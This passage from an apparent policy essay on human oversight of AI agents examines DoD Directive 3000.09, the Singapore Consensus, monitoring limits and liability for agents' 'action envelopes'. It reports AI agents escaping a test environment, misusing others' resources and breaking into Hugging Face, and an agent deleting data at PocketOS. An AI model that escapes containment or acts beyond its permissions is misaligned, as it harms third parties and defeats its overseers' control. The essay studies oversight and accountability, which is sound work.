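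The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input.

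For most autonomous weapons, the directive requires officials to approve the weapon rather than each attack. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into use. Among other things, they check that the weapon is designed to keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. This is close to an action envelope, except that the people who authorise it are among the most senior in the department.

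One exemption from this senior review covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These attacks come too fast or in too great a number, the same two problems that make it unworkable to approve each action in cyber defence. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense had already allowed supervised weapons to defend against such attacks.

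The exemption covers only weapons that target objects, such as incoming rockets, rather than people, and these weapons must still go through testing and legal review. The operator must also be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. That last condition is hard to reconcile with the half-second veto that Singer described for the C-RAM, which is this kind of weapon.

The directive also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so nobody can cite it to show that automatic cyber defence is forbidden or allowed. The exclusion doesn't mean that the department thought cyber operations needed no human judgement, since other rules may cover them.

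The directive comes closest to requiring human judgement about each action when a weapon would attack people or attack at a time the military chooses. In those cases, either an operator picks the targets or senior officials have to accept that the weapon will pick them. The directive is least strict when an enemy controls the timing, the target is an object and lives depend on a quick response. General AI agents rarely work under these conditions, so the directive's reasoning supports more human judgement for them than for missile defence.

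The 2023 wording may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would offset the risks of a rapid update if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement.

### Guidance that accepts the limits of approval

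The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus states in Principle 10 that, as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the Consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes.

Under the principle, humans should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can combine approval of some actions with live monitoring, batch review and help from AI reviewers. They can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

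Earning autonomy in this way is sensible, but collecting the evidence may take longer than it seems. Suppose a company will drop approval once it is 95 percent confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful. If its reviewers catch every harmful action, they need to review about 30,000 actions in a row without finding a harmful one. If they catch only 13.6 percent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they need about 220,000. The agent's vendor may well have replaced the model by then.

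Governments give similar advice. Bengio and colleagues quote a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which calls for human approval at "significant checkpoints or action boundaries". The framework lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. The Five Eyes cyber agencies published guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in May 2026.

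A company doesn't break the law just by ignoring this advice. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", and the government frameworks are guidance rather than legislation. Article 14 will become binding on its scheduled dates, but only for high-risk systems. Directive 3000.09 already binds the US Defense Department, but not the companies that sell or use ordinary AI agents. After an accident, though, a claimant can cite voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have known and done.

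### California's case against OpenAI

A court may soon have to consider such evidence. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Its claims are allegations that the state has yet to prove.

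The state's complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards during testing, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

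OpenAI disputes that it was careless. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), its spokesman described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This could help OpenAI if it shows that the company's precautions were as good as anyone's. It could also hurt OpenAI by making it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

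In the introduction to its complaint, the state criticises the safeguards used in place of human approval, claiming that the isolation was faulty and the monitoring inadequate. It doesn't argue there that a person should have approved each of the agents' actions. The agents' speed would therefore be a poor defence, because a court could accept that no one can review hundreds of agents action by action and still find that OpenAI should have noticed an attack that, according to the state, lasted about two and a half days.

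Whether safeguards were adequate depends partly on what better ones would have cost. Under a classic test in American negligence law, from the judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. California's claims are not ordinary negligence claims, so a court need not apply this test, but it is still useful for thinking about adequacy. Suppose monitoring a week-long test around the clock costs $20,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million break-in from 1 percent to half a percent. The monitoring prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so the company should pay for it.

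The test counts harm to outsiders in full. A company deciding whether its agent may act before anyone checks will naturally consider its own losses, but may leave out the harm a mistake would do to others. Being liable for that harm gives the company a reason to include it.

### Should the person who sets the envelope answer for it?

If nobody can judge an action in time, the responsibility could rest with the person who allowed it in advance. Ghanem's scheme supports this approach by recording the name of anyone who widens an envelope. That person is better placed to take responsibility because they can spend a week on the decision, ask for tests and refuse, while the employee with 1.8 seconds per action can do none of these things. Recording the name also stops a company from blaming "the AI" for something that one of its managers permitted.

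However, the person who sets an envelope may not know what it allows. In a sense, Crane authorised the deletion at PocketOS by creating the key, but Crane did not know what the key allowed. Railway had designed the key's powers and the deletion process, Cursor supplied the agent, and Anthropic supplied the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, and argue that agents widen the gaps between what model developers, system providers and deployers know. Blaming Crane alone would just move the crumple zone from the reviewer to the customer. Railway was better placed to prevent such accidents, and could do so for all its customers at once.

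A named person can fairly answer for an envelope only if they have good information about it. A starting point is what Nannini and colleagues describe as a provider's basic task, listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The person also needs to know how often the agent broke its limits in trials, how often the monitors missed it, and how long a full recovery takes. Much of this information belongs to vendors, so customers would have to demand it in their contracts.

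The person who signs the envelope needs the authority to refuse a deployment, narrow the envelope, stop the agent, and spend money on monitoring. A junior engineer who can't delay a product launch shouldn't sign. Senior people have more authority, but they may sign too many envelopes to read them. The Pentagon can ask three top officials to study a new weapon because it builds relatively few, but a company with thousands of agents would have to reuse a small number of standard envelopes.

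Personal responsibility could also make people too cautious. A manager who fears blame for blocking legitimate activity may set a cyber defence system to require human confirmation before every action, as in Heinemeyer's case of the five-day ransomware attack. Whoever chooses that setting should answer for attacks that succeed while the system's recommendations go unread.

The company should remain liable to the people its agent harms, even if a named employee signed for the agent. An employee usually can't pay for a large loss, and the company profits from the agent's speed. The employee's responsibility is better treated as an internal matter, judged by what they knew or should have found out when they signed.

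Their approval should also lapse when the system changes enough. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets take it outside the original approval. A company could likewise require new approval when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent. Until someone approves the new model, the company could keep running the old one or switch the agent off.
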